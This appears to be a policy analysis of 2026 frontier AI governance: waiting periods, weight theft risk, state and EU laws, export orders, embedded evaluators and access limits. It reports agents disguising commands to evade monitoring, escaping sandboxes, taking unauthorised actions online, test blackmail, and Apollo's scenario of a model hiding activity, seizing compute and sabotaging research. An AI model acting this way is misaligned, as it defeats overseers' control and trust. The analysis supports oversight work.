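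The staff transfers could help or hurt the security of the model weights. People who work on pretraining or inference may well have access to the weights, and so may alignment researchers who retrain models. If Anthropic withdraws transferred employees' old permissions, the number of people with access needn't rise. If it lets them keep those permissions and adds new ones, a thief who steals one account could have more ways to reach the weights.

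The 14-day wait does not require Anthropic to delete copies, close accounts or disconnect servers. At 1 megabyte a second, a thief could send out 1.2 terabytes during the wait, more than twice the size of the 4-bit version of the hypothetical model. If the company chose to cut weight access from 100 people to 20 for those two weeks, the insider risk in the first year would fall only from 9.5 to 9.2 per cent. The same cut for 90 days would lower it to 7.7 per cent.

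The wait could also help by keeping a new model's agents out of much of the company's AI research, where they need the widest access, until people know more about how they behave. The 24-hour review of Mythos Preview was too short for the roughly 300,000 interactions that testers would have needed to catch very rare behaviour. Over 14 days, that is about 21,000 interactions a day, which staff could plausibly reach by using the new model for ordinary coding.

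Anthropic's rule permits ordinary coding, which annawang's would forbid. A company that follows annawang's rule has less exposure during the wait, but its testers have to produce all the varied work themselves.

### How much time the measures buy

Amodei designed the wait to slow the loop in which each model speeds up work on the next. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, estimates the effect using the group's mathematical model of how AI progress might accelerate. In that model, a 14-day wait that applied throughout the acceleration would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. A legally required wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months.

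The six-week training delay slows progress much less, postponing dangerous capabilities by two or three days, though Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. Research continues during the delay, so the company has better methods when training starts. The delay therefore matters more for the security of the weights than for the pace of AI.

In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same project's model to estimate how long a waiting period would delay superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. In the model, a 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126 days. The effect is small because researchers keep using the best model that has completed its wait, which is only slightly behind the new one. Amodei had written that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, but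 Gould and Bostock conclude that his proposals would not provide that much time.

Both sets of estimates come from one forecasting model, so their rough agreement is weak evidence that they are right. Lifland also stresses that the uncertainty is high. The explanation for the small effect is more convincing than the exact number of days, since Anthropic's rule clearly allows research with older models to continue.

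### Critics and Amodei's replies

Lifland supports the waiting period but wants a longer one, and would rather limit the computing power that companies use for AI research. Amodei is open to such limits, according to Johnson, but prefers to block training or deployment until a company has matching safeguards, because this rewards companies for making their technology safer.

Lifland and Amodei disagree more deeply about how much time is needed. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate one. Amodei calls a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that the technology will bring great benefits.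 He also believes companies can build it safely, and writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

Mowshowitz (2026) questions the strategy behind the voluntary measures in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Amodei calls the strategy a "Race to the Top", in which Anthropic adopts a safer practice and competitors copy it, partly because job candidates tell those competitors that the practice drew them to Anthropic. Mowshowitz likes this effect on recruitment but considers Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate". If the standards are inadequate, a company that stays ahead to set an example also pushes its competitors to build dangerous models sooner.

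Amodei accepts part of this criticism. He writes that being ahead gives Anthropic more influence but also speeds up the field, and that the strategy still works to some extent for a company that isn't leading. Being ahead also creates a security risk, because the leading company has the weights that thieves want most. The training delay could reduce that risk a little if competitors do not catch up. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

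### OpenAI's proposal of the same day

A few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman. It argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could rise as safety methods improved and human abilities grew, but a developer would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold.

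OpenAI wants all the leading companies to accept the same limits so that cautious ones do not fall behind. It suggests measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, and says the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. But Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that the company does not say where that threshold should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, dismisses the proposal as a fancy way of saying "there are no limits".

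Downes's criticism is fair as long as no one has set a numerical limit. If the companies agreed on one, it would restrict how capable a model becomes, whether or not anyone releases it, so a thief could steal only a model below the limit. Anthropic's 14-day wait can't limit theft in this way. A company can calculate perplexity during pretraining, before most of its staff have used the model. However, the score might not show that someone had later retrained a copy to make it more dangerous, and a limit on capability does not reduce the number of people or machines with access to the weights.

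OpenAI also says that it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped a training sandbox, and that this came "at a real competitive cost". Unlike Anthropic's wait, this pause stopped some uses of models that already existed. With fewer agents running, an intruder would have had fewer credentials to steal and less activity to hide behind, but OpenAI still had to protect the models' weights.

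## Laws and outside scrutiny of internal use

The pauses Anthropic and OpenAI began in 2026 were voluntary, and either company could end its own at any time. California, New York and the European Union, however, have passed laws that deal at least partly with models a company uses only internally. These laws mostly require companies to document how they manage the risks and report those risks to a government office. They don't require companies to get permission before using a model internally, or limit how many people can have access.

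| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | EU (AI Act and code of practice) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 2 August 2025, with enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
| Covers purely internal use | Yes | Yes, with a link to New York | In part |
| Regular reports on internal use | Every three months, to the Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, to an office in the Department of Financial Services | No fixed schedule |
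| Theft of weights is reportable | Only if it leads to serious harm | Only if it leads to serious harm | Yes, within five days |

### California

SB 53 applies to any company that has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). The law applies even if no one outside the company ever uses the model. Developers with revenue above $500 million in the previous year have the heaviest duties.

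These large developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must explain how the company manages risks from internal use, how it reviews them before deciding to use a model "extensively internally", and how it protects unreleased weights from theft by insiders and outsiders. The law sets no minimum standard for that protection, so a company with weak security could apparently comply by describing it honestly.

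Every three months, the company sends the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from internal use. It can set a different reasonable schedule. The summaries are exempt from public records requests, and the office must restrict them to staff who need to read them. This makes sense for security, since a good summary might help a thief, but it also keeps outsiders from knowing which models a company has reported.

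Under SB 53, a company has 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Stealing weights counts only if the theft "results in death or bodily injury" or contributes to a catastrophe, such as an attack that causes more than $1 billion in damage. If a spy copied the two-terabyte model from the earlier examples and took it abroad, the law wouldn't require the company to report the theft until somebody used the copy to do serious harm.

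The Hugging Face break-in in July is harder to classify. It caused no known injuries, and nothing suggests damage on that scale. However, an incident also counts if a model deceives its developer to get round monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The law exempts evaluations designed to elicit this behaviour. ExploitGym was designed to elicit hacking, not deception of OpenAI, so the exemption might not cover the agents that disguised their commands. OpenAI would still have had to decide whether the deception showed a materially higher catastrophic risk.

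### New York

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Much of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats California's law, including the clause on unreleased weights and the narrow definition of a reportable theft.

New York is stricter about timing. A company has 72 hours to report an incident once it has good reason to believe one has occurred, and it needs the office's agreement to depart from quarterly summaries. It can face a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one, and failing to follow its own framework counts as a violation. The office can also write rules that require more reporting, so it could fill some of the law's gaps without new legislation.

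Large developers must register with the office too, naming their main owners and people the office can contact, but they don't have to list their models. The act covers only models that someone develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York, so it might not cover a withheld model that a company builds, runs and uses only in California. If an engineer in the company's New York office used the model every day, it would be harder to argue that the act didn't apply.

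### The European Union

The EU's AI Act was written mainly for models that reach the market. *General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a summary by the law firm AKD, describes an exception for a company that uses its own model purely for internal processes. The exception applies if those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights.

Using Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis would probably qualify, but using it to keep a commercial service running probably would not. Using it to write training code for the next commercial model could be argued either way. Kwon and Casper read other parts of the act as covering a system that a company puts into service for its own use. They note a separate exemption for systems developed and used solely for scientific research, but a company that also uses the model for routine work would struggle to claim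 it.

Developers can show that they comply by following the code of practice, but they may choose another way, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The European Commission says the code's safety and security chapter applies only to the few companies with the most advanced models. In that chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) ask companies to protect their models against theft, including by insiders, throughout the models' lives. If a spy stole a copy of a model, a company that follows the code would have to report the theft within five days, even if nobody had used the copy.

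The code requires less of developers for internal use itself. A developer must give the EU's AI Office a detailed report on a model when it places the model on the market. For a model that stays inside the company, Kwon and Casper found that the main document is the company's general safety framework, which may contain little about any particular model.

### What the laws leave to the company

Kwon and Casper published their analysis in January 2026, before New York finished amending its law, but their main criticisms still apply. One is that neither state defines "extensively". Thousands of Google employees used Gemini 4 Argon before its release, which is clearly extensive. OpenAI's Internal Model 1 had few human users but ran a large share of the tens of thousands of agents in the July experiments, so a company that counted only people might decide this use was not extensive.

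Another criticism is that the laws are written as if a model changes little between reports. A company can retrain an internal model or connect it to new tools at any time, because no customers need a stable version. Neither state law defines which changes require a new disclosure before the next summary, and in the EU the developer decides whether a change is big enough to matter. Nearly all of Anthropic's serious incidents with Mythos Preview involved earlier versions, which a quarterly summary could easily leave out by describing only the final one.

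Regulators also depend on what the company tells them. They receive summaries rather than the underlying test results, and Kwon and Casper found nothing in either state law that provides an independent way to check those summaries. By contrast, American nuclear plants have government inspectors on site, and drug companies must submit detailed plans before they begin trials.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill introduced in Congress in September 2025, would let regulators demand a company's code, data and model weights. Kwon and Casper point out that regulators would first have to know which company to investigate, and that the bill's penalties apply only once a company releases a system. The bill would also create a security problem, because any weights sent to the government would be another copy to protect.

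AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends the emphasis on transparency, arguing that AI changes faster than detailed rules can follow. That is a good reason not to write today's security measures into law, but a less convincing one for keeping thefts out of the incident reports, since what counts as a theft doesn't change with the models.

The state laws may not last. In September, Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would override them and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

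### Mythos Preview and the February risk report

Anthropic's first risk report, published on 24 February 2026, did not cover Mythos Preview, which the company's staff began using that day. Under the scaling policy that took effect the same day, a risk report covers all of Anthropic's publicly deployed models. It covers an internal model only when Anthropic determines that the model "could pose significant risks above and beyond those posed by our public models".

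Critics asked whether the report should have covered Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had just held back for a 24-hour review because it expected the model to be very capable. Some found it suspicious that the report and the start of internal use shared a date. Deliberate timing is less likely, however, because Anthropic could have kept the model out of the report without raising the question by starting internal use a day later.

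Anthropic does not seem to have answered the critics directly. The closest it came was its April risk update, which discussed the model at length and judged the catastrophic risk to be low. Anthropic's admission that it had not known how risky the early versions were helps to explain the omission, but also shows the policy's main weakness. If the company has to report a model only after determining that it is riskier, knowing less about the model makes a report less likely.

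The laws would have done little to fill the gap. In February, New York's act was not yet in force and the European Commission could not yet enforce its rules. California's law applied if the model was above the size threshold, but it requires a public report only when a company "deploys" a model, which means making it available to a third party. Access for development or evaluation doesn't count, so Anthropic could share Mythos Preview with outside testers without publishing a report.

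That changed when Anthropic offered the model to its cyber defence partners on 7 April. Anthropic published a system card that day, which the law accepts as the public report. Until then, the state could have learned of the model's internal use through a confidential summary, but these summaries are quarterly, and the six weeks of internal use could have fallen between two of them. The public can't tell whether Anthropic mentioned the model to the state earlier.

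SB 53 also forbids developers from making materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. A critic might argue that a risk report is misleading if it omits the company's most capable model. Anthropic could point to its finding that the risk was low and to the policy's wording.

*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, is a proposal from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. It proposes that a developer write a report whenever it begins internal use of a substantially more capable or riskier model. In the report, the developer would describe the safeguards and remaining risks, and argue that the model is safe enough to use. Developers would use the same format for California, New York and the EU.

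Under this scheme, Anthropic would have had to report on Mythos Preview in February. OpenAI would have had to report on Internal Model 1 if it was substantially more capable or riskier than earlier models. Maheshwari and colleagues would generally let a company focus on its most capable or riskiest internal model, which keeps the work manageable. But the company has to know which models it is running, and in July OpenAI took six days after its first shutdown to find another version from the same family.

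The scheme also includes indicators of insider threat, which Maheshwari and colleagues intend mainly for regulators, in confidence, rather than for the public summary. The number of people who can copy the weights, for instance, would be useful to a regulator but also to a foreign recruiter. The developer would still write the report, so a regulator would need another way to check the number.

### The June order

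In June 2026 the US government went further than any of these laws by barring some of Anthropic's own staff from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. On 12 June, days after Anthropic introduced the models, the Commerce Department ordered the company to obtain a licence before giving access to any foreign national, anywhere in the world.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) confirms that the order covered "foreign national Anthropic employees". Albergotti's *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* (2026) notes that there are many of them. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign customers from American ones, so it disabled both models for all customers. It did not explain how it would stop its foreign staff from using them.

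The government was concerned about misuse of the models rather than theft of their weights. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an American company had reportedly warned officials that researchers could get past the safeguards and use the models' full hacking abilities. Anthropic replied that the demonstration it had seen found only minor, known flaws that other public models could also find. O'Brien (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* that Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, reached much the same view after reviewing an analysis by Amazon. A way past the safeguards matters little for an employee who can already use a helpful-only version.

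On 26 June the department exempted Anthropic's foreign staff and selected partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Fable 5 stayed under the order until 30 June, when a further letter, quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), ended the requirement for both models. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic then restored access to Fable 5 worldwide. The order had therefore barred foreign staff without a licence from Mythos 5 for 14 days and from Fable 5 for 18.

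Export rules can apply to people inside the United States because showing controlled technology to a foreign national there may count as a "deemed export". Mayer Brown considers the department's use of this power new. The order in effect treated querying a model like having access to its weights. Earlier controls concerned a model's weights or source code, and the department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using cloud software remotely was not an export.

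Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests it may not already have had that power. One of Anthropic's customers, which has employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* noted that outsiders had trouble judging the dispute because the government had not published the order.

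The order was badly targeted as protection against theft. It cut off a Canadian engineer who only sent the model queries but not an American administrator who could copy its weights. Americans can also be spies, as Ana Montes was for Cuba. If 40 of the 100 people with weight access in the earlier example were foreign nationals, excluding them for 18 days would lower the annual risk of insider theft only from 9.5 to 9.3 per cent.

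A lasting ban could reduce the risk more, but with much greater drawbacks. Mayer Brown warns that, on a broad reading, foreign employees who develop or maintain AI infrastructure might need licences. Some of those employees presumably help keep the weights secure.

### Outside reviewers

Outside reviewers can check some claims that regulators have to take on trust. On 20 October, METR published its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, the risk of its models causing catastrophic harm through misaligned goals was low. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models' abilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training.

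METR called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. METR also saw examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, which led it to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The review concerned the models' behaviour rather than theft, but weak monitoring would also make it harder to notice an agent looking for credentials near the weights.

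Anthropic's November measures include embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. They can see how staff use a model and ask about things a written report omits. They may also catch a problem before the next quarterly summary is due.

According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. This implements the voluntary accord that companies signed with President Trump in September. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January, so the auditors may start work without knowing exactly which standards to apply.

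Illinois will require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028, which neither California nor New York requires. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes detailed rules on the auditors' competence and conflicts of interest. The lack of agreed standards could also hamper these audits. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, found that most AI-specific risk standards predate today's general-purpose models and suit narrower systems.

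Each reviewer also adds to the risk of theft by being one more person with access. Under the earlier illustrative figures, ten evaluators who can only query a model would add about 0.01 percentage points to the annual risk, while ten who can copy its weights would add about one percentage point. Much of the work needs only the lower level of access. An auditor can check who approved each copy of the weights from the company's records, and METR's investigators at OpenAI worked from messages and transcripts. An evaluator who wants to study a model's internals may need more access.

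The law offers little protection against theft by an evaluator. In California and New York, a company's framework must address theft by "internal or external parties", which covers evaluators whether or not they count as insiders, but neither law has rules for vetting them or securing their computers. Anthropic's own controls, such as approved devices and a second person's approval, should apply to evaluators who work on its systems. But Anthropic does not promise that its ASL-3 protections will stop employees who can request access to systems that hold the weights, and it is unclear whether it would treat embedded evaluators differently if they had the same permissions.

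The forum members who gained access to Mythos Preview in April used an evaluator's credentials. Giving evaluators company laptops and accounts that expire would make this kind of misuse harder. Evaluators' notes also need protection. For instance, someone who stole the METR employee's description of how to get past one of Anthropic's monitors could use it without the employee's account.

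## Restricting internal access and its cost to research

A company can lower the risk of theft by letting fewer people and agents use a withheld model, but it will usually learn less about the model. How much less depends on whose access it removes. An engineer who asks the model to fix code and a researcher who retrains it learn very different things and expose the weights in different ways.

Some of the people with access are now employed by other organisations. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names METR as one of the company's embedded evaluators. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment.

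The table compares this arrangement with five others. The cases are only rough matches, since most companies use several arrangements at once.

| Arrangement | Exposure added | Research it allows | Similar case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed storage | Storage and key administrators; backups | None on the model itself, only on saved transcripts and results | OpenAI's lockdown of Internal Model 1's family, July 2026 |
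| Small group with query access | Running servers and their administrators; a few accounts | Tests of behaviour and dangerous abilities; mathematics | Alpöge's work on the Riemann hypothesis with an unreleased Claude |
| Small group with weight access | People who can copy the model; altered copies | Fine-tuning and any study of the model's internals | The Middlebury Institute's retraining of GPT-2, 2019 |
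| Query access for all staff | Many accounts and laptops; more servers, perhaps in more data centres | Discovery of rare faults in varied work | Google's use of Gemini 4 Argon, September 2026 |
| Agents with access to company systems | Credentials that agents hold or find; activity that can hide an intruder | Study of long, realistic tasks; automated AI research | Anthropic's use of Claude Mythos Preview from February 2026 |
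| Selected outside partners | Another organisation's staff and security; extra copies if partners receive weights | Independent checks; specialist tests; cyber defence | METR's team at Anthropic, October 2026 |

Letting even one person use a model kept in sealed storage makes its weights much more exposed, because they then have to sit decrypted on running servers. Giving a second person query access adds little exposure beyond one more account. A company that already runs the model for five evaluators therefore gains little security by refusing access to a sixth.

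Accounts with access to internal models still need careful management. *The Hidden AI Frontier* (Delaney and Acharya, 2025) gives the example of a US government employee who accidentally leaked access to at least 52 of xAI's internal models in July 2025.

### What each kind of study needs

Researchers need only query access to run behavioural tests on a model. In one test from *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), a Claude model handles e-mail for an invented organisation. It reads that a man named Kyle plans to wipe the model and that he is having an affair. The researchers count how often the model tries to blackmail him.

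An ordinary customer's account may be too limited for a thorough test. A model that refrains from blackmail because it recognises the test gives much the same reply as one that objects to blackmail, and its written reasoning may be the only visible difference. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a primer from the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, recommends giving evaluators access to this reasoning, the ability to fine-tune the model and connect it to tools, and enough time.

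Interpretability researchers need the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes. To find out whether a model distinguishes tests from real work, they might run it on a few hundred of each, record the activations and look for a pattern that appears only in the tests. They can then suppress that pattern, much as Anthropic did in its 24-hour review of Mythos Preview.

Activations take up a lot of space. If a model has 100 layers and computes 10,000 two-byte numbers in each layer for every token, its activations take up 2 megabytes per token, or 2 gigabytes for a thousand-token conversation. Fifty such conversations would use up the 100 gigabytes a year that RAND's suggested egress limit allows for the two-terabyte model, so researchers have to analyse most activations inside the protected network.

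Raw activations can also reveal the weights. Much of a model's computation is multiplying a list of numbers by a table of weights. If the list has 10,000 numbers, someone who records the input and output of that step for 10,000 suitably varied tokens can work out the whole table with ordinary algebra, apart from small rounding errors. Letting researchers export unlimited activations is therefore close to giving them the weights.

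Fine-tuning is training a finished model a little further on chosen examples, and it requires a copy of the model that researchers can modify. Kutasov and colleagues fine-tuned many versions of the same models to find out which examples improved behaviour. Each version is another model to protect and eventually delete. Stix and colleagues cite reports that some companies let staff make their own versions, which are hard to track and which other employees may reuse without checking.

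### Fixed tools inside a protected network

The approved functions that RAND suggests would let researchers use activations and altered copies without being able to take them away. For the study of whether a model recognises tests, the company might need four of these fixed tools:

- one that runs a batch of prompts and saves the activations inside the network
- one that trains a small program to tell tests from real work using those activations, and reports its accuracy
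- one that runs the model again with a chosen pattern suppressed, and returns the text
- one that fine-tunes a temporary copy on the researcher's examples, answers queries to it, and deletes it after a week

Researchers get most of what they wanted from the model's internals, and only text and a few summary figures leave the network. The engineers who maintain the tools still need access to the weights, but a dozen of them might support a hundred researchers.

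Restricting access harms research mainly by delaying it. Suppose the researcher wants to trace a promising pattern through a part of the model that none of the tools can reach. An engineer has to write a new function, and the security team has to check it. If that takes two weeks each time, a project that needs five new functions in succession is delayed by ten weeks. On a small model with published weights, the researcher could have made all five changes themselves in a few days.

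The tools also work best for questions that someone anticipated. Interpretability is a young field, and its researchers often write new software because they don't yet know what to look for. If they can't, they may stick to the experiments the tools make easy and miss something important.

Isolating the whole network has greater drawbacks. Delaney and Acharya warn that completely isolated networks could slow development and make it harder to hire people used to Silicon Valley's open culture. Companies with weaker security could then reach powerful capabilities first. A safety team might accept isolation more readily than a product team because it has no product to ship, but it competes for many of the same people.

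A sensible compromise is to develop a method on a weaker, less sensitive model, where researchers can change anything, and use the fixed tools only to test the finished method on the withheld model. This saves time if the results carry over to the withheld model.

### Does safety research need the strongest model?

The best-known argument against studying weak models is in Amodei's September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that slowing down in 2023 to work on alignment would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Models then couldn't act coherently as agents or carry out significant deception or cyberattacks, so there was little of the relevant behaviour to study. He argued that current models are "an almost endless gold mine of insight".

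This is a good argument about 2023, but it doesn't show that researchers in 2026 need the strongest model. Kutasov and colleagues ran most of their experiments on Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, both well behind Anthropic's best model by the time of publication. Sonnet 4 could already sabotage a rival's research or blackmail someone in a test, so researchers could study those faults in it directly.

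Researchers first trained Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in dilemmas similar to those in the tests. Misbehaviour across three tests fell only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the examples also gave the AI's ethical reasons for its choice, the figure fell to about 3 per cent. A much smaller set of examples, in which a user faces the dilemma and the model gives advice, worked equally well and produced the best behaviour in a broader assessment.

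The models' age was even an advantage, because both had finished pretraining before Anthropic published its account of the blackmail tests, so neither could have learned about the scenario from it. A newer model might behave well only because it recognises the scenario.

It is less clear how far the results carry over. Anthropic has used the methods on every production model since Claude Opus 4.5 and has seen improvements, but it also changed other parts of its training, so the methods may account for only part of the improvement. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that they have no systematic evidence about how the methods scale. They also report that Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained directly on dilemmas like those in the tests, almost stopped blackmailing people but still misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training.

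In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) built research agents from Claude Opus 4.8 and assigned each agent one of ten known faults to correct, such as deception or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Each agent searched the literature, proposed a method and trained a target model for about 30 minutes on a single chip. The best methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger than the target, and they beat the methods of 28 experienced human researchers, who had up to eight hours each.

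That is encouraging, but 4.7 times is not a very large difference in size. If the target had 20 billion weights, the result would be evidence about a model with 94 billion, less than a tenth the size of the hypothetical trillion-weight model. The faults also had public benchmarks, so the agents had clearly defined problems to fix and could measure whether they had succeeded.

The experiment suggests that a company could use a withheld model for research without anyone retraining it or copying its weights. The stronger model did the research, using tools and a place to run code, while the weights that changed belonged to a smaller model. The company would have to check the results carefully, though, because a model with goals of its own might sabotage research meant to remove those goals.

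Weaker models are least useful for discovering faults that come with greater ability. Mythos Preview was better than Opus 4.6 at finishing hidden tasks unnoticed, and more tests on Opus 4.6 could not have measured the difference. Wide use then revealed faults in Mythos Preview that early tests of the model had missed. Researchers therefore have to study the strongest model, but they can do much of that work by querying it and giving it realistic tasks.

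Testing on an older model first helps most with fine-tuning. Suppose a team wants to compare 50 sets of training examples. If it compares them on an older model and tries only the best three on the withheld one, it makes three altered versions of its most valuable model instead of 50. It might discard a set that would have worked only on the stronger model, but that risk seems reasonable unless the early results are very close.

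### Apollo Research's two scenarios

In the Apollo primer, Stix and colleagues focus mainly on what a company's own models and staff might do, rather than on theft, but they propose many of the same restrictions.

In their first scenario, a company loses control of a model that it has given the broad goal of improving its AI research. The model cuts training costs to a third, so the company gives it more computing power and less supervision. The model then runs into ethics reviews, legal checks and people who want to change its goal. It receives a reward each time it gets round one of these obstacles and produces a good result. Eventually it hides what it is doing, secures computing power for itself and sabotages research that might expose it.

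The speed of research makes this harder to catch. Stix and colleagues start from an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given result to a third each year. If AI help cut it to a ninth instead, a year's progress would take six months, since a ninth is a third of a third. Reviewers would have half as long to examine each new model before the next one replaced it.

Parts of this scenario have since happened at OpenAI. But in July 2026 its agents were apparently trying mainly to learn how a test was scored, which is far from a lasting plan to gain power inside the company.

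The second scenario could happen even if the model behaves as intended. An executive and a few trusted researchers have unrestricted access to their company's next model. They use it to write propaganda, find people's weaknesses and plan complicated schemes, perhaps without intending to misuse it at first. An ordinary conspiracy needs many helpers, any of whom might refuse or talk to a journalist, but a small group with capable AI agents needs far fewer. In the extreme case, the group uses these agents to seize control of a government. Outsiders might see no warning, because a company can improve its models through better software without building a new data centre.

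Against both dangers, Stix and colleagues propose written rules on who may use an internal model and for what. They distinguish three kinds of use:

- light help with everyday tasks
- support for part of a project
- work as a "virtual worker" that makes its own decisions

A security research team might have full access while the sales team had little or none, and agents would have their own permissions. More capable models would be available to fewer people and for fewer uses.

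The company would test the model for scheming, the secret pursuit of goals its developer did not intend, before anyone used it internally. It could also cap the share of critical code the model writes by itself. An oversight board could review usage daily, audit permissions and decide whether internal use should go ahead. Stix and colleagues also want security of at least SL4 by the time a model can replace a top AI researcher, which is demanding for companies still struggling with SL3.

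The main difficulty for researchers is that people get access only if they can show they need it. An evaluator can easily explain why they need a model. A researcher who vaguely suspects a fault in its behaviour may not be able to, and a product engineer who would have found the fault by accident won't apply. A company could reserve some access for exploratory work, with a time limit and a log instead of a detailed justification.

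### The danger of keeping a model among a few people

Narrow access protects against thieves and uncontrolled agents, but it is also the starting point of the primer's second scenario. Stix and colleagues acknowledge that limiting a model to selected teams may reduce accountability, and that limiting it to the company's leaders could leave little or no meaningful oversight.

Amodei has made a similar point about his own industry. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes a January essay in which he ranks AI companies as the next tier of risk after authoritarian governments. These companies control large data centres, have the greatest expertise in using the models, and in some cases can influence hundreds of millions of users. If such a company kept its best model for a handful of executives, few people would be in a position to object to how it used that power.

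One reply is that the people who oversee a model don't have to use it. A board member can read the logs of an executive's requests without an account on the model. That would help against casual misuse. But executives may control the logging system or the board member's job, so at least some of these people should come from outside the company.

Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes the role the company hopes outside evaluators will play. Evaluators embedded in the company can watch a model develop during training and report incidents. Anthropic and Accenture, a consulting firm, each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build up this kind of work. Anthropic says there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

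The first results show that secrecy limits what the public learns even when outsiders have access. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up the company's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose which important evidence it had to leave out. This is much better than no outside check, but members of the public have to trust METR's judgement of evidence they can't see.

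Outside testers can also find faults that the developer would want to know about. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests, which put other people's computers at some risk. According to Anthropic, the model was running without cyber safeguards and the testers had deliberately given it internet access.

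Restricting copying of the model much more tightly than querying would better address the worry about unnoticed faults, because thousands of people could still notice odd behaviour. Agents need more caution because they hold credentials.

Wide query access does less to prevent an abuse of power, because an executive might have a helpful-only version while everyone else uses one that refuses to plan a coup. Stix and colleagues suggest borrowing from the controls on nuclear weapons, which prevent anyone from acting alone. A company could require two people to approve any use of a helpful-only version, including by its chief executive, with one approver from outside the executive's chain of command.

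### When the developer has paused

A developer that pauses has to decide what to do with the model it already has, as OpenAI had to in both of its 2026 pauses. In August, it paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks, according to *阿莫迪让AI自己“长”出道德，终于见效了？* (2026), an article on the Chinese business and technology site 虎嗅网. The September pause, which also covered evaluation, began after a research model exploited a misconfigured DNS resolver, which looks up website addresses. About a week later, OpenAI cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

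Stopping evaluation made sense while the sandboxes were unsafe, but it also kept OpenAI from learning more about the models through those tests. Discussing a pause in 2023, Amodei asked what anyone would do with the extra time. For a developer that pauses now, studying the model is one of the better uses of that time, and it requires running the model.

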